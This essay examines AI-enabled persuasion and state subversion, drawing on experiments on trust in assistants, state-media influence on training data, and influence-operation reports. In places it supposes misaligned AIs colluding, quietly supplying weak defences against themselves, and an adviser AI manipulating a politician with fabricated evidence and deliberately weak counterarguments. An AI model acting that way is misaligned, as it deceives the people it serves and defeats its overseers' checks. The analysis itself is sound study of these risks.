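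Kokotajlo doubted that anyone would have a trustworthy analyser close to the persuader's level. In his scenario, the leading US company absorbs or crushes its domestic rivals. A Chinese competitor might have a comparable AI, but that AI is also misaligned, and American leaders wouldn't trust it anyway. He feared that a six-month lag would be too much for the defenders. He would be more optimistic if several US companies stayed within three months of the lead, but he expected the extra work of making an AI trustworthy to delay a careful company by more than three months.

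Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, thought a six-month lag was tolerable because an AI would need years to build the physical infrastructure for a takeover. He also took Buterin's argument as a reason not to merge all advanced AI projects into one, since a single company with a trustworthy AI could make a large difference.

Davidson's reply is less reassuring about persuasion because persuasion needs no factories. In the naval-base case, an intelligence service with a six-month lead would stay ahead throughout the six-week campaign. But it is unclear how much that lead would matter, because monitors weaker than the persuader still gave useful protection in simulations. The evidence supports Buterin's view when the capability gap is modest, and nobody has been able to test the enormous gap that worries Kokotajlo.

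The dispute over loyalty is harder to settle. Kokotajlo noted that in the scenario's worst ending, humanity never learns how to make AI loyal to anyone. Demski added that the defences would come from AI systems, and that the best of these systems would all be allied with one another. They could fail to invent a defence that would stop them, or supply a poor version of it.

Davidson replied that this would risk giving them away. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defences and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the experts thought of an excellent idea that the AI had left out, the company would have some evidence that the AI was holding back, and could train it not to. Davidson conceded that a company probably wouldn't go to that much trouble.

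Kokotajlo expected such evidence to be too ambiguous. He argued that even if outside experts listed ten reforms that would stop OpenAI from gaining unaccountable power, and OpenAI was carrying out none of them, people wouldn't agree that this proved bad intentions. A misaligned AI could similarly put a lot of visible effort into harmless defences and neglect the few that mattered.

Davidson also questioned whether misaligned AIs would stick together. One of them might gain more by informing on the others, especially if people offered it a deal that the courts would uphold. Lukas Finnveden, another participant, supported such offers but doubted that people would credibly promise enough. He also thought that beyond some level of AI capability, humans probably couldn't tell which AI was being truthful about the others.

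The naval-base case already has a milder version of Demski's problem. The fake accounts and the voters' assistants run on the same model, so a tactic the model fails to recognise could work on every voter.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI, asked why defensive tools so rarely exist before the harm does. His example was AI-induced psychosis, in which conversations with a chatbot feed someone's delusions. If defensive AI tends to stay ahead, he asked, where is the AI that talks people out of their delusions? The basic ability existed by 2024, when Costello, Pennycook and Rand showed in an experiment with willing participants that a chatbot could weaken belief in conspiracy theories. The monitors that researchers tested in 2026 were also experimental, which supports Yudkowsky's point that a defence can be feasible long before people have it.

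Buterin's fallback is to protect politicians, civil servants and key staff at some companies. In his experience, many of them already consult several AIs when making decisions. This could help if a cabinet were deciding the future of the naval base, but not in a referendum, where every voter decides. Even in the cabinet's case, ministers would still need a trustworthy analyser.

### Does persuasion have a ceiling?

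All this assumes that a vastly more intelligent AI would also be vastly more persuasive. Barnes gave an evolutionary reason to doubt it. Humans have always lived among others who would exploit them, so people who acted against their own interests after a short talk with a stranger would have fared badly. We should therefore expect it to be hard to manipulate people in important ways when they don't trust the persuader.

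The experimental results are compatible with this. Conversations with an unfamiliar AI typically moved policy attitudes by around 10 points, and much of that faded. If each tenfold increase in training computation continued to add 1.6 points, a thousandfold increase would add about 5. That is a long extrapolation, and changes in post-training mattered more than size. But much of the AI's lead over expert debaters seems to have come from how much it could write, and that advantage is limited by how much people can read.

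The evolutionary argument doesn't apply to persuaders whom people have good reason to trust. Barnes described an assistant that is reliable about everyday matters, where its user can see whether it was right. She then reasonably starts asking it about things she can't check, and lets it summarise the news. Eventually she depends on it so much that switching would be difficult. Such an assistant could greatly influence her opinions without being brilliant at arguing.

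A 2026 post on LessWrong applied this to politicians advised by a misaligned AI. In its example, the AI tries to convince a politician that a longtime adviser is secretly working against him. Over a month, evidence builds up from a remark by his chief of staff, a think-tank report and angry emails from constituents. AI has shaped or invented much of it. When he asks for the case against the claim, the AI gives him the weakest arguments it can find. He has ignored its warnings before and regretted it, so he believes this one. The post concludes that such an AI could persuade most people of something slightly outside normal opinion, but not that one plus one equals three.

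One reader replied that human experts already mislead politicians, for instance by exaggerating threats in their own field, and that democracies have survived this. He also thought the story was more about people deferring to a competent adviser than about persuasion. The distinction matters because even if there is a limit to how far any argument can move a voter, it would not protect a voter who follows her adviser without asking for arguments.

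### Trust in assistants that are always wrong

The best evidence on misplaced trust comes from four experiments by Cameron Jones and colleagues, published in November 2026 as *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*. In the first three, American undergraduates answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and facts. They then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers.

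The first four conversations gave the assistant a track record. For some people it argued for the right answer every time, and for others it always argued for the wrong one. In the fifth conversation it always disagreed with the participant. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, while others got no feedback. The table shows how many people adopted the assistant's answer to the fifth question:

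| Participant's initial view on the fifth question | Feedback | Assistant previously always right | Assistant previously always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure (experiment 1) | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure (experiment 2) | No | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and correct (experiment 3) | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Confident and correct (experiment 3) | No | 38% | 48% |

Even with feedback, the bad assistant persuaded most unsure participants. The ten-point gap in the last row, in favour of the assistant that had always been wrong, could be due to chance. The figures for unsure participants are also less dramatic than they look, because about 40 per cent of them would have been expected to switch by chance.

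People in the second experiment rated the bad assistant as saying incorrect things more often than the good one (an average of 4.0 versus 3.0 on a scale from 1 to 7), but they followed both equally often. Even with feedback, people couldn't tell whether an assistant that kept getting things wrong was making mistakes or had instructions to mislead them. Trust generally seemed to start high and fall only when people saw proof of errors.

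The result closest to Barnes's worry is the 67 per cent in the third row. These people were about 95 per cent confident in a correct answer, and an assistant that had given them only four good answers persuaded two-thirds of them to abandon it. Feedback had taught them to trust the assistant, which made them easier to mislead when it began giving wrong advice. A hostile assistant could do the same deliberately by giving reliable advice about train times and tax forms for months and lying only about the naval base.

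The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers and gave participants feedback after each question. Across all five conversations, people ended up agreeing with the AI 83 per cent of the time and with the human advisers 65 per cent of the time. A perfect record also helped the AI more than it helped the human advisers. In the fifth conversation, the AI persuaded 90 per cent of people if it had been right every time, and 55 per cent if it had been right half the time. For human advisers the figures were 51 and 45 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

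These puzzles were short and had little at stake, so political convictions may be harder to shift. But people also rarely get prompt feedback on political questions, and a voter who follows her assistant's advice on the naval base may never learn whether it was right.

### Who supplies personal assistants

Two of the largest AI companies now offer personal agents, assistants that can act for their users without waiting for a request. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts with Meta's agent, Muse, in its first month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). That is under 3 per cent of the two countries' population, and some account holders may rarely use the agent.

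OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send emails and make purchases through accounts the user connects. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that OpenAI launched them in September 2026 for people paying $100 a month and opened them to $20 subscribers in December. According to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, Dots learn what matters to their users and find ways to help before being asked. The company's examples include spotting a higher internet bill and claiming money back when a television drops in price.

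An agent that already reads someone's messages would be well placed to watch for manipulation. But Dots don't fit Buterin's idea of an assistant that runs on the user's own device. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that each Dot can connect to more than 4,000 apps and has its own cloud computer. OpenAI therefore controls the machine as well as the model. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes its agent as secure and private, but an assistant could keep all its user's secrets and still be disloyal, for example by steering her towards a particular product.

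Cost may also leave users with a weaker model than the attacker's. An intelligence service could pay for the best model in every conversation, while a company with millions of $20 subscribers has a strong reason to check their messages as cheaply as possible. OpenAI has described Dots as "compute-heavy", and Forlini reports that it now sends different tasks to different models to save computing power. One of the newer ones, GPT-6.2 Sol, costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on harder everyday tasks. A low price doesn't have to mean poor protection, because newer models can be both cheaper and better.

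### Commercial aims and flattery

Assistants also have to make money for their suppliers. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, expects Muse to earn more per user than the company's apps, according to Bell (2026) in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*. OpenAI reportedly expects to spend $45 billion more in 2026 than it takes in. An agent that shops for its user could bring in revenue by favouring companies that pay its supplier.

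Neither figure shows that Muse or Dots steers anyone, but the experiment by Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, in which a shopping model secretly promoted certain books, shows how well such steering could work. A company could use the same method in politics if it sold influence over its assistant's political answers or had its own stake in a vote.

Flattery can mislead people without anyone intending it. Developers often train models on users' ratings, and people tend to rate an answer highly when it agrees with them. Barnes warned that this would teach assistants to give good arguments for what a user already believes and weak versions of the opposing arguments. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, flattery was the strategy most closely associated with successful persuasion, though this doesn't prove that it caused the success. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues also found that warning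 people about a chatbot's tendency to agree barely changed its influence.

In the naval-base case, a voter's own assistant could help the attacker by flattering her. Once the fake dock worker has half-convinced her, she might ask the assistant whether he has a point. An assistant that tries to please her will say yes, and she will take its answer as independent confirmation.

### State influence over widely used models

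A state can influence an assistant directly by regulating the company that makes it. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* describes Chinese rules that require AI companies to restrict politically sensitive content. *DeepSeek for healthcare* gives an example from DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models are popular abroad. When the researchers asked a DeepSeek model about the government's past public health failures, it replied that it was important to focus on "the positive achievements and continuous improvements" in the sector.

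Models from outside China can have a slant too. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* compared how models from different regions rated political figures, and found that the ratings depended on both the model's region and the language of the question. The researchers found it difficult to separate the possible causes, which include training data, local norms and legal restrictions.

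States can also influence models they don't regulate, because developers train models on text from the web and states write a lot of it. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traced this influence in six studies, five of them on China. The researchers began with a large public collection of web pages that developers can use for training. About 3.1 million of its Chinese-language documents, or 1.64 per cent, shared long passages with news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. That is about 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders and institutions, the share reached 24 per cent.

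To find out whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers further trained copies of Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model whose original training included little Chinese. They trained some copies on news scripted by the state, and others on either unscripted news from state-controlled media on the same topics and dates or ordinary Chinese web pages. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the model answered political questions in Chinese more favourably to Beijing than the original model almost 80 per cent of the time. The other two sets of documents had a weaker effect in the same direction. Asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the one trained on scripted news answered no and referred to a "people's democracy".

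Commercial models show a matching pattern. On a companion website, Waight and colleagues report that people who compared Chinese and English answers to the same questions rated the Chinese one as more favourable to China in 75.3 per cent of cases. Replications with newer models gave similar results. Across 37 countries that each have a language spoken mostly there, models questioned in that language also tended to be more favourable to the government where the media were less free.

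The comparison between countries can't establish the cause, because people in those countries may write more favourably about their governments for other reasons. The training experiment is stronger evidence of cause, but Llama 2 is old and small, and commercial developers mix state news with far more other text. Waight and colleagues believe that states have influenced commercial models unintentionally so far, but worry that they will now start to do it deliberately.

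### Propaganda planted for machines

Russia's Pravda network already appears to be doing so. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports that the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. In an audit of ten leading chatbots, about a third of the answers repeated the network's false stories.

Planted articles can affect an assistant in two ways. If they get into the training data, they can influence everything the model says on a subject, but only after developers train a new model. The assistant can also find them when it searches the web to answer a question. This can work much faster, as when AI tools repeated the false claims in the fake video about James Talarico.

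The danger is greatest where reliable sources are scarce. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which collected 118 million articles from state media, found that such media supply as much as 17.8 per cent of the web data in Uyghur. It also found that when models retrieve state media written for foreign audiences, their answers to the same question vary more between languages. In the naval-base case, if few people speak the country's language, a couple of hundred articles about contaminated groundwater could make up most of what an assistant finds on the subject.

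Developers can filter some of this out. TildeOpen's developers, who built an open model for European languages, excluded blacklisted sites known for disinformation and sites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network's. This works well when an operation uses its own web addresses. But in the Chinese data, a blacklist of official outlets would have missed most of the matching documents. Only 12 per cent came from a known government or news site, because many other sites had copied or quoted the text.

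Copying also weakens Buterin's premise about variety. A voter might read about the groundwater in a local blog, a fishing forum and her assistant's summary without realising that all three are based on one press release from the rival state.

### Are open-weight models a remedy?

An open-weight model solves several of these problems. It can read a voter's messages on her own laptop without sending them to anyone, and a company can't quietly change it the week before a vote. Outsiders can also study it closely, as Waight and colleagues did with Llama 2. The voter might not need a large model, since Gemma 3 4B was among the best small monitors in simulations.

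Buterin concludes that opposing open-weight models on principle is becoming riskier. He thinks defence is hopeless only if one actor gets far ahead of everyone else, so spreading the technology helps to preserve a balance. Kokotajlo agrees with him about this but rejects much of the rest of his argument.

But publishing a model's weights doesn't reveal what it has learned, because the weights are billions of numbers that nobody can simply read, and many developers don't release the training data. Testers have to ask the model questions and may not ask the right ones. *Friend or Foe?* (2026), which tested open-weight models on Russian disinformation, describes language as an "ideological switch" in such models. A model could therefore pass every test in English and still give slanted answers in the voter's own language.

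Anyone can also alter an open-weight model and publish the result. Since 6,400 articles were enough to shift Llama 2's answers about China, an intelligence service could train a popular model on a similar amount of material about the naval base and release it as a free privacy tool. A careful user could guard against tampering by checking that her copy is identical to the developer's original, but this would not protect her from a slant in the original.

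Attackers benefit from open models too. In the LessWrong discussion, Yonathan Arbel pointed to the many "uncensored" versions whose safeguards hobbyists have removed. Researchers have also made a small open-weight model considerably more persuasive by choosing the best of its draft replies.

Running a model locally doesn't protect it from planted articles either. A local model that searches the web finds the same pages as one in a data centre. If it never searches, it can't check claims about events since its training, which would include most claims in a six-week campaign.

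Different assistants can partly make up for some of one another's weaknesses. A voter could use a local model to read her private messages and ask a commercial assistant about specific public claims, without showing it the conversation. Software could also put each question to a model in several languages and warn her when the answers disagree. She would then know where to be careful, though not which answer was right.

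Most people won't set this up themselves, so someone else will have to choose the models and test them. Buterin supports initiatives such as Public AI, partly to spread AI capabilities widely. A public body could publish its tests in the country's own language and let outsiders repeat them. But it would have to be independent of the government, because the government is one of the persuaders in the naval-base referendum.

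## Could a state dominate a rival by subversion instead of war?

If the rival state uses foreign accounts to win the naval-base referendum, it will have changed one decision. The target country will still have its army, its courts and a government that may now trust the rival even less. To dominate the country without a war, the rival would have to win many such contests, and keep winning after people began to suspect it. States have tried to subvert one another for centuries, and that record can help us judge what AI might add.

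### Why states choose subversion

In *A Measure Short of War*, their 2025 book on great-power subversion, the historian Jill Kastner and the political scientist William Wohlforth argue that states have used subversion since ancient Greece for much the same reasons. Kastner explains these reasons in Massari's 2026 profile of the same title. Subversion costs far less than war, and an attacker who fears retaliation can scale an operation back. If the victim's public hasn't yet heard about the operation, its leaders have room to decide how to respond.

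Diplomacy, unlike subversion, is open. An ambassador may give a speech to win over the local public, but everyone knows whom she represents. Espionage is secret, but it collects information, whereas subversion tries to change something. The Wall Street Journal's *A Measure Short of War Review* notes that Kastner and Wohlforth reserve the word "subversion" for attempts to undermine accepted authority by reaching into a rival's domestic politics. An agent who copies a secret agreement on a naval base is spying, but if he pays an editor to attack the agreement, he is engaged in subversion. Governments often combine these tools, negotiating while they subvert each other and continuing the subversion during a war.

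Great powers at peace mostly limit themselves to propaganda and disinformation against each other, because a coup attempt or an assassination could start a war. They have used much harsher methods against weak states. *Realism and great power subversion* (Wohlforth, 2020) explains this pattern as the result of states rationally weighing the benefits of subversion against its drawbacks. It concludes that subversion between great powers has major consequences only under limited and reversible conditions.

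Philip II of Spain tried subversion when the stakes were very high. He had been king of England through his marriage to Mary I, and lost the crown when she died. After diplomacy failed to win England back from Elizabeth I, he encouraged Catholic uprisings and plots to kill her, while she supported Dutch rebels fighting him. Neither ruler got what they wanted, and in 1588 Philip sent the Armada to invade.

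In the 1870s the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck had the more modest aim of keeping France a republic, because he thought a restored monarchy would threaten his newly unified country. He used a press campaign and bribes to nudge the French that way. France remained a republic, but many French voters wanted one anyway. Kastner compares such efforts to fertiliser, which can make the difference, though a farmer can't always tell how much it helped.

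### The record in numbers

Levin (2017), in *Does foreign meddling in elections matter?*, identified 117 attempts by the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia to help one side in a foreign election between 1946 and 2000. That was about one in nine competitive elections for a national executive. The help raised the favoured side's vote share by about 3 per cent on average, enough to decide many close elections.

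Few of these interventions relied on persuasion alone. Great powers also supplied campaign money, released damaging information, and threatened or rewarded the whole country. A few days before Yugoslavia's 2000 election, for example, the United States publicly promised to lift sanctions if Slobodan Milošević lost power. His opponent won outright with 51.7 per cent of the vote. Levin estimates that without US help the two would have finished about three points apart, and neither would have won a majority.

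Open interventions like this one worked better than covert ones. A government that offers to lift sanctions gives voters a real reason to change their vote, which a fake dock worker can't do. Foreign powers also usually need local help. Levin, in *Meddling in the Ballot Box*, calls election interventions an "inside job" because they usually happen only when an important domestic actor wants them. Interventions can also backfire. In a country's first competitive elections, foreign help lowered the favoured side's vote share by 6.7 per cent on average, according to *Dragging Them over the Finish Line*, a chapter of the same book.

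Overthrowing a government is a more ambitious goal. Lindsey O'Rourke's *Covert Regime Change* (2018) counts 64 covert and 6 overt US attempts during the Cold War. Ryan Grauer reports in *Roundtable 13-3* (Rovner, Grauer and colleagues, 2021) that only 39 per cent of the covert attempts, about 25, replaced the leader. Success was most likely against weak states that were both democracies and US allies.

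Replacing a leader also gave the United States little control over the new government. Over the following decade, the new governments were no less likely to get into military disputes with the United States than governments it had left alone. They were no more likely to vote with it at the United Nations or to increase their trade with it. Governments that survived a US attempt to replace them moved further from US preferences.

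Some successes were larger than these averages suggest. After Britain and the United States organised the overthrow of Iran's prime minister in 1953, a friendly monarch ruled the country for about 25 years. The 1979 revolution brought decades of hostility.

Twitter accounts run by Russia's Internet Research Agency had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout in 2016, according to the most detailed study of online propaganda. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) matched survey answers from 1,496 US users to the posts in their feeds. In the last month of the campaign, the average feed contained about 4 posts a day from the Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Self-described strong Republicans received about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats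 or independents did, so the campaign mostly reached people who were already likely to support Donald Trump.

The study can't show that Russia's wider effort had no effect, because it leaves out other platforms and the emails that Russian intelligence stole and leaked. The agency's accounts mostly broadcast short posts, whereas AI can hold a separate conversation with each voter.

### Speed, intensity and control

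Maschmeyer (2021), in *The Subversive Trilemma*, offers an explanation for this disappointing record. Subversion works by secretly exploiting weaknesses in somebody else's system, such as a newspaper, a political party or a computer network. The attacker wants three things from an operation:

- speed, or a short time between starting the operation and seeing its effects
- intensity, which combines how severely the operation affects each target with how many targets it affects
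- control over the system and over the effects the operation produces

Improving an operation's speed, intensity or control tends to worsen the other two. An attacker who hurries has less time to study the target, and so makes mistakes and risks discovery. An operation that affects more people gives more of them a chance to notice it. More control takes more preparation and often means choosing fewer targets. Maschmeyer argues that an attacker can maximise at most two of the three, and that one who pursues both speed and intensity is especially likely to lose control.

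He developed the theory mainly to explain why hacking has achieved less than many experts predicted, and tested it on five major Russian cyber operations against Ukraine. His other examples include Stuxnet, the computer virus that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges. It spread far beyond its target, apparently by accident, and an antivirus company in Belarus discovered it.

AI helps subversion most by speeding it up. Emzari Gelashvili, a former Georgian security official, describes a Soviet operation in the Washington Examiner's *The Soviet Union spent billions infiltrating the West* (2026). In 1983 the KGB planted a letter in an Indian newspaper claiming that the Pentagon had created AIDS. It later brought in a scientist to make the claim look academic, and the story reached American television only in the late 1980s. An AI model could write the letter, a scientific paper and translations of both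 in an afternoon. It couldn't make a television producer trust them that quickly, so the whole operation might still take months.

AI can also make subversion more intensive, because a chatbot can hold long conversations with thousands of people at once, as long as they are willing to talk. Earlier attackers had to choose between sending a leaflet to a million people and having an agent spend an evening with one of them.

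Control improves least because, although AI personas don't get drunk, defect or ask for more money as human agents might, the attacker still can't control how voters react, what the other side does, or whether someone discovers the operation. If each conversation independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposing the operation, an operation with 1,000 conversations would have a 90 per cent chance of staying secret (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰), but one with 50,000 would have a chance of less than 1 per cent.

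Assistants could make exposure more likely, even if they change few users' minds. If their reports of suspicious accounts raised the chance of exposure to 1 in 1,000 per conversation, the smaller operation would have only a 37 per cent chance of staying secret. The defender would have to deal with false reports, as with any detector.

Maschmeyer thinks discovery usually ends a subversive operation, because the victim can arrest the spy or repair the software. This is less true of propaganda. When the US Justice Department seized dozens of websites from a Russian campaign called Doppelganger in September 2024, the campaign's operators had replacements running within 24 hours, according to Gelashvili. Exposing a fake account also doesn't undo its effect on voters unless they hear about the exposure and reconsider before the vote.

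### AI-assisted operations in 2025 and 2026

AI companies' reports provide much of the public evidence of how states use AI for persuasion. OpenAI rates covert campaigns on the six-step Breakout Scale. A category 1 campaign spreads no further than its own accounts on one platform. A category 4 campaign reaches mainstream media, and a category 6 campaign leads to a policy response or some other concrete action.

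The table shows five operations from four OpenAI reports: *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026), *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026), *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026), and *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (October).

| Operation and likely origin | Main use of AI | Known reach | Category |
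|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Clark (Russia) | Internal reports about a fake research centre in Latin America | Operators said news outlets had picked up their false stories | 5 |
| No Bell (Russia) | Articles and posts about African politics | News sites in Africa published articles under an invented academic's name; one Facebook page had about 3,000 followers | Low 4 |
| Fish Food (Russia) | Posts and comments for the pro-Russian Rybar network | One batch of tweets got between 57 and over 150,000 views each | High 3 |
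| International Burke Institute (Russia) | Posts promoting a self-described expert community | Few views for most posts; Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers | Low 3 |
| Tech and Tariffs (China) | Comments and cartoons criticising US policy | Little or no engagement | 1 |

Dark Clark is the first category 5 operation that OpenAI has disrupted, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Its success doesn't seem to have come mainly from AI persuasion. Antoniuk reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) that the operators recruited people in Latin America who did much of the centre's research, apparently without knowing that they were working for Russians. Some of the operators' claims of success come from reports to a superior, whom they had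 reason to impress.

The same OpenAI report describes an Iranian operation that used a similar method. Its operators invented seven Western journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026).

An existing audience seems to matter more than the quality of the text. The Fish Food tweets provide a rough natural comparison, because six accounts posted tweets produced by the same prompt. The tweet with over 150,000 views came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, and the one with 57 views came from an account with 827.

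The largest effort OpenAI described came from China. In October 2025 a person with links to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. Two weeks later the same person asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. Other reports from this user described "cyber special operations" with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese open-weight models that the operators ran themselves. The campaign's hashtag against Takaichi spread little.

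All these ratings measure how far material spread, not whether it changed anyone's mind. Official inquiries often don't assess this either. US intelligence agencies concluded in 2017 that Vladimir Putin had ordered the campaign to influence the 2016 US presidential election, but they did not assess whether it affected the result.

The reports are also a biased sample, because companies can't see what operators do with models they run themselves. And attackers may not yet have used the best models. None of the influence operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 used its most capable model classes, Fable and Mythos. The modest results so far are therefore weak evidence about what a well-funded intelligence service could do with the strongest models.

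### From persuasion to dominance

A state that wanted to dominate a rival through persuasion would have to:

1. reach enough people
2. change their views
3. keep their views changed until a decision
4. turn opinion into policy
5. avoid exposure and retaliation
6. repeat all this until the rival can no longer recover

AI has helped most with changing people's views, but getting their attention is still hard and the effects fade. A state can time a campaign so that the effects last until a single referendum, but it can't do this for every decision a rival government makes over several years.

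The naval-base referendum makes the fourth step look easier than it usually is, because the vote itself decides whether the base closes. If parliament made the decision instead and the next election were three years away, the government could wait for public opinion to change, even if the accounts had convinced 60 per cent of the public that the base should close. The attacker might then try to influence ministers directly, which is why Buterin would protect decision-makers first, or it could support a party that opposes the base. But a party has its own aims, and once in office it might close the base and then quarrel with its foreign supporters over fishing rights.

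Exposing a subversion campaign can also undo its success. After an online campaign helped a little-known candidate win the first round of Romania's presidential election in November 2024, intelligence services reported signs of foreign involvement and the constitutional court annulled the result. A different candidate won the new election in May 2025. Romania thwarted the campaign, whatever its aim, but it had to cancel a vote and went through half a year of political turmoil.

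Subversion is much harder when it has to work repeatedly. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has an 80 per cent chance of success at each of the first five steps. Its chance of changing one decision is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. If it must change four decisions in a row and each attempt is independent, its chance falls to about 1 per cent.

But the decisions may not be independent. An early victory could put friendly people in charge of broadcasting, the police or the election office, making the next victory easier. If the first success raised the chance of winning each later decision to 70 per cent, the chance of winning all four would be 11 per cent. Whether subversion can lead to dominance therefore depends heavily on whether each success makes the next more likely. O'Rourke's results suggest that it usually doesn't, since even governments the United States had helped into power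 were no more likely to support it.

An attacker's most realistic goal is to change a single decision. A small shift can change the result of a close vote, as the earlier example of pivotal voters showed, and Levin's 3 per cent average suggests that foreign powers have decided elections before. Some decisions also matter for decades. A country that leaves an alliance may not get the chance to rejoin, even if most of its voters soon regret leaving.

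An attacker can paralyse a state without winning a stable majority or keeping its message consistent. It can support both sides of a dispute, cast doubt on election results and make every compromise look like treason. Gelashvili argues that Soviet operations mostly aimed to exhaust trust in this way, not to convert people to communism. It is hard to say how often this works, because divided countries usually have plenty of domestic causes of division, and rivals who alternate in power can keep opinion split without foreign help. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful link between exposure to the Russian accounts and polarisation. Paralysis also has limited uses, because a deadlock that may stop a parliament from sending ships to help an ally will also stop it from approving a treaty the attacker wants.

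Controlling a state is much harder. The attacker would have to get its way on taxes, appointments, arms purchases and alliances, often against people who have strong interests and know these subjects well. Nothing in the experiments or the historical record suggests that messages from strangers could achieve this against a major power. The closest historical cases involve weak states, and usually money or force as well.

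A state could more plausibly gain lasting influence by supplying the assistants that a rival's citizens and officials use every day. This would solve the problem of reach, and the effects would fade less because the assistant could return to a subject for years. The supplier would still face the trilemma. A strong slant towards one country's interests would be easier for testers to find, while a slight one would take a long time to have much effect and might not change the decisions that matter. A government that noticed the slant could also ban the assistant, although people who had come to depend on it might resist.

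### Open and closed societies

Open societies are easier for a foreign state to reach than closed ones. Its operatives can join their forums and text their voters, who decide who governs. A closed state can block foreign networks and chatbots and punish people who pass on foreign messages. It may also have no competitive elections for an attacker to influence.

Kastner nevertheless argues in *It's dictators, not democracies, that are vulnerable to subversion* that dictatorships are more vulnerable than democracies, and that people underestimate how well democracies cope. She thinks that if Russia's 2016 campaign aimed to weaken the United States or change its foreign policy, it largely failed, because its exposure led to better cybersecurity and new institutions. Congress alone provided more than $1 billion in election security grants. Voters in a democracy can also reverse a decision at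 the next election without overthrowing their system of government.

Dictatorships could be fragile for other reasons. If people are afraid to say what they think, their rulers can't easily tell whether a foreign campaign is working. Power is concentrated, so an attacker may need to influence only a handful of people around the leader. A leader who fears subversion may also dismiss or imprison capable officials on weak evidence, and an attacker could supply that evidence by using AI to forge convincing documents. Authoritarian governments take the danger seriously. Kastner notes that when protests brought Western-leaning governments to power in Georgia, Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan between 2003 and 2005, the Russian government saw them as part of a Western campaign advancing towards Russia.

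O'Rourke's data seem to suggest the opposite, since US covert operations succeeded most often against democracies. But those democracies were also weak and allied with the United States, so US agents may have found it easier to operate there. The evidence can't show which type of government is more exposed overall. Outsiders can probably change a single decision more easily in an open society, while a closed one may look stable until it suddenly collapses.

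Open societies can also harm themselves by overreacting. Wohlforth warns of "subverting yourself", in which a democracy that exaggerates the threat represses suspected foreign agents and restricts free speech. The United States has struggled to find the right level of defence. According to Gelashvili, a federal appeals court found that the US cybersecurity agency had played a leading part in pressuring platforms to suppress Americans' political speech. The agency has since lost much of its disinformation staff, and the government disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in 2025. A country may therefore lose the defences it built after one attack before another comes.

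Open-weight models weaken a closed state's control over information. A censor can block a foreign chatbot, but a citizen can copy a model onto an offline laptop and ask it about banned subjects. But the model would have no information about last week's protest and couldn't connect her with other critics of the government. The state can also use such models to help run fake accounts, monitor what people write, and answer critics with friendly conversations instead of sending the police.

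The main loss to an open society from capable local models is early warning. OpenAI learned about the Chinese "cyber special operations" because one person asked ChatGPT to edit his reports. If he had used a local model for this as well, OpenAI wouldn't have seen them. Platforms and intelligence services would then have to find such operations from the outside. But local models also give citizens monitoring assistants that neither a foreign supplier nor their own government can switch off.

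### Deterrence

A government might deter subversion by punishing attackers, but it first has to identify them. OpenAI traced the Chinese campaign against US data centres only to what was probably a private company working for provincial governments, so it is unclear how much Beijing knew. Fake organisations with unwitting local staff, like the one in the Dark Clark operation, make attribution even harder. A government may not have enough proof to convince its allies until long after the vote.

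Elizabeth could answer Philip's plots in kind by helping his rebels, but a democracy has few ways to reach the public of a state that blocks foreign networks. Its own citizens may also object when they learn what their government has done. Open responses such as sanctions, expulsions and publishing the evidence are less likely to provoke that objection, and Levin's finding that open interventions work better than covert ones suggests that the benefits of secrecy don't always outweigh its risks.

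These difficulties mostly protect small operations, which victims may decide to tolerate. But leaders who discovered an attempt to take control of a great power would still have armed forces and strong reason to treat it as an attack. Kastner sees a pattern in which war follows if subversion fails and both sides consider the issue existential. To avoid war, the attacker would have to finish before anyone in power understood what was happening, which would require speed, intensity and control all at once.
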